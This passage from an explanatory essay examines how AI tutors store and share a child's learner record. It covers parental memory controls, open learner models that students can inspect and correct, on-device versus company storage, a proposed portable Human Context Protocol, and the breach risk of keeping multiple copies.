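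The memory setting is all or nothing, so a parent can't keep the memory of a sign error and delete the memory of a diagnosis. It is also unclear what turning the setting off does. When OpenAI announced the controls, it said ChatGPT wouldn't "save and use memories" with memory off. Its current help page describes the setting only as controlling the use of memories, and contains no commitment to delete existing entries. By contrast, turning off the separate Health feature does delete the health data the teenager connected.

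Google mostly withholds the feature instead. It requires a parent to switch Gemini on for a child under 13, and doesn't offer these children Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats to an account. It also advises parents to tell children not to share family information with Gemini or confide in it. These restrictions and the minimum age of 18 for Google's saved list protect a child's privacy, but they also prevent Gemini from keeping a note of the minus sign.

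The CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill, would impose federal rules on teenagers' access to AI and their parents' role in it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes it. Mullin (2026) calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. This worry is reasonable for memory, because parental access that suits a 13-year-old could expose a 17-year-old. But voluntary controls protect only the families that set them up, and a teenager can refuse an invitation to use them. A law could require cautious defaults for every minor's memory without prescribing how much each parent may see.

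### Letting students see and correct the learner model

A student can't give informed consent to a profile she never sees. An open learner model is a profile that the student can inspect and, in some systems, challenge. Susan Bull and Helen Pain's Mr Collins, a language-tutoring program from 1995, recorded two confidence ratings for a student's knowledge, one from the program and one from the student, and the student could dispute any difference between them.

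*IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor with a single learner record that includes mastery estimates, misconceptions and review dates. Six programs work from this record, but only one component may write to it, and the system keeps versions of it. When a learner submits a corrected solution, she immediately sees her new mastery estimate and when to review the skill.

Students have good reason to check such estimates, particularly if a language model produces them. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) compared a language model with a neural network built for knowledge tracing. Even after nearly 198 hours of additional training, the language model was about 6% worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it made more errors early in a sequence, when a tutor has the least information about a student. Some of its mastery estimates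 also moved in the wrong direction. Maya could notice this if the tutor showed the estimate next to the answers it was based on.

Accepting every correction, however, could make a wrong estimate permanent. Suppose the software estimates a 0.30 probability that Maya can expand brackets, and she insists that she can. If it let her set the estimate to 1, the knowledge-tracing formula could never lower it, no matter how many wrong answers she gave, because an estimate of 1 leaves no probability that she lacks the skill.

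The software could instead treat her claim as evidence. If 80% of students who have mastered a skill say so, and 40% of those who haven't say the same, then

L = 0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.46.

With the slip, guess and learning rates used earlier, two right answers would then raise her mastery estimate to 0.96, above the usual threshold of 0.95. Without her claim, they would raise it only to 0.93. Her objection therefore helps her reach the threshold, but she still has to show that she can do the work.

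The evidence that students learn more when they can see their learner model is encouraging but mixed. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven (2017) ran two classroom experiments with 302 students aged about 12 to 14 learning to solve equations. In the first, students who could see their model learned more. In the larger second experiment, they learned more only if they also shared control over which problems to do next. The students assessed themselves and viewed their skills but did not rewrite the model, so the results don't establish whether correcting it helps.

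Corrections also have to last. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, studied 19 people who used an emotional-support companion for 14 days. One problem they found was forgotten corrections, and they recommend memory that users can inspect and revise. Tutoring software would need to store Maya's correction with the entry to avoid recreating "struggles with fractions" from old sessions the following week.

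### Company, school or the learner's own device

When the company holds the record, it can improve the tutor and restore Maya's profile if she loses her tablet. But its staff may be able to read the record, and she may have to start again if she leaves the service. A school has a duty to its students and can choose a vendor on their behalf, but the vendor usually still stores the data, so making the school the legal custodian may not change which computer an intruder would attack.

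The third option is to store the record on Maya's device. The text of her whole year would easily fit, at about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph. But if the tutor uses a language model on a company's server, the device has to send the relevant entries there with each question. The company still receives those entries, so local storage limits what it keeps between sessions only if it deletes the messages.

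Running the memory software locally would reduce this exposure. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes combining small local models with fixed rules, and sending sensitive work to a larger model only with explicit permission. The report notes that most current memory systems depend on models running elsewhere. Keeping the record on a child's device also has practical weaknesses, since a sibling who knows the passcode can read everything, and if the device belongs to the school, the record may disappear when the child returns it.

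### Taking the record along

The same report came out of a March 2026 workshop that Stanford HAI organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division. It proposes a Human Context Protocol, a common way for different services to read and update a personal record that the user controls. In its example, Alice switches from one mathematics app to another and lets the new one read her mathematics profile. The profile lists mastery estimates (such as 0.92 for linear equations), preferences, dates and recurring errors, including Maya's error, "negative-sign distribution".

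If Maya changed tutors, the protocol would work like this:

1. The new tutor asks to read her mathematics skills and errors.
2. A permission service checks that Maya's family has approved this kind of access.
3. A "context router" selects the sign error and her preference for diagrams, and leaves out everything the tutor doesn't need.
4. A log records what the new tutor read and when.
5. The tutor sends new results back to the record, and the family can end its access at any time.

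The design separates what a user has declared from what a model has inferred, and lets the user see and correct the inferences, which could include an entry like "low motivation". It would also let Maya take her mastery estimates with her, which goes further than the GDPR's right to portability.

The protocol is still a proposal, and it has gaps. Ending a tutor's access stops further reading but doesn't remove copies the tutor has already made. Nobody can remove entries from the append-only log, so it would have to avoid repeating sensitive content. Mastery estimates may not transfer well between companies, because an estimate of 0.78 for factoring depends on how one company defines the skill and sets its slip and guess rates.

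Any mistakes in the record would move with it. The report's sample vaccination record is marked "confirmed" and was last updated on 2 February 2026, but it lists a flu vaccination on 12 October 2026, more than eight months later. This is only a slip in an invented example, but it illustrates that an entry can have a date and a source and still be wrong.

Google already offers a cruder way to move a record. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers, and then pastes that summary into Gemini. Users can also upload their chat history. They must be 18 or older, and the tool doesn't work with school or supervised accounts. The help page also excludes Europe, but The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that Google is now introducing the tool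 there.

The summary may leave things out, as the assistants in FORGETMENOT did when researchers asked them what they remembered. Gaertner points out that software, rather than a person, assembled the "durable synthesis" in Google's demonstration from months of passing remarks. The import also makes a copy, so the old company keeps its record until the user deletes it.

The table compares the options under US law. The on-device column assumes that the company keeps nothing between sessions.

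| | Company | School | Learner's device | Portable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | The user, some staff, and parents of children under 13 | Parents, authorised school staff and the vendor | Anyone who can unlock the device | Services the family approves, and possibly the host |
| What happens after a change of school or service? | It stays with the old service until deletion | The old school keeps or deletes it, and the vendor follows its contract | It moves with the device, if the new tutor can read it | The new service asks for access |
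| Who answers for a breach? | The company, to regulators | The school and its vendor, depending on contract and state law | Often nobody except the family | Unsettled |

The Stanford HAI report leaves open how to define accountability for a breach and what to do when schools choose the tools and "consent" for families. It also leaves open how a portable record can give families more control while schools own student records.

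### A record that follows a child

A portable record would save Maya time. Without one, a new tutor might need three exercises to estimate each of her 60 skills, or 180 exercises in total, which would take about five weeks of sessions. She would get some useful practice from them, though, and a well-designed test would be shorter.

A convenient record could attract new readers. A standard format would make it easy for a university or employer to ask for someone's whole learning history, even though a sign error she made at 12 has no bearing on a job application at 22. She could refuse, but if refusing counted against her, her consent would not be freely given. Stanford HAI lists restrictions on secondary use among the safeguards such a system needs.

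Each extra copy of a learner's record adds to the risk of a breach. Suppose Maya uses a different company's tutor each year from 8 to 18, each company copies her record, and each copy has a 1% chance of a breach per year. If every company keeps its copy until she is 18, the copies exist for a combined 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 years, and the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99⁵⁵ = 42%. If each company deletes its copy at the end of its year, the chance is about 10%. Whether the old companies delete their copies therefore matters at least as much as who holds the main record.

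Maya's conversations don't need to be transferred to a new tutor. Her mastery estimates, current errors and two or three settings would give it most of what it needs. These could expire a year after their last update, and the tutor could check any doubtful estimate with a couple of exercises.
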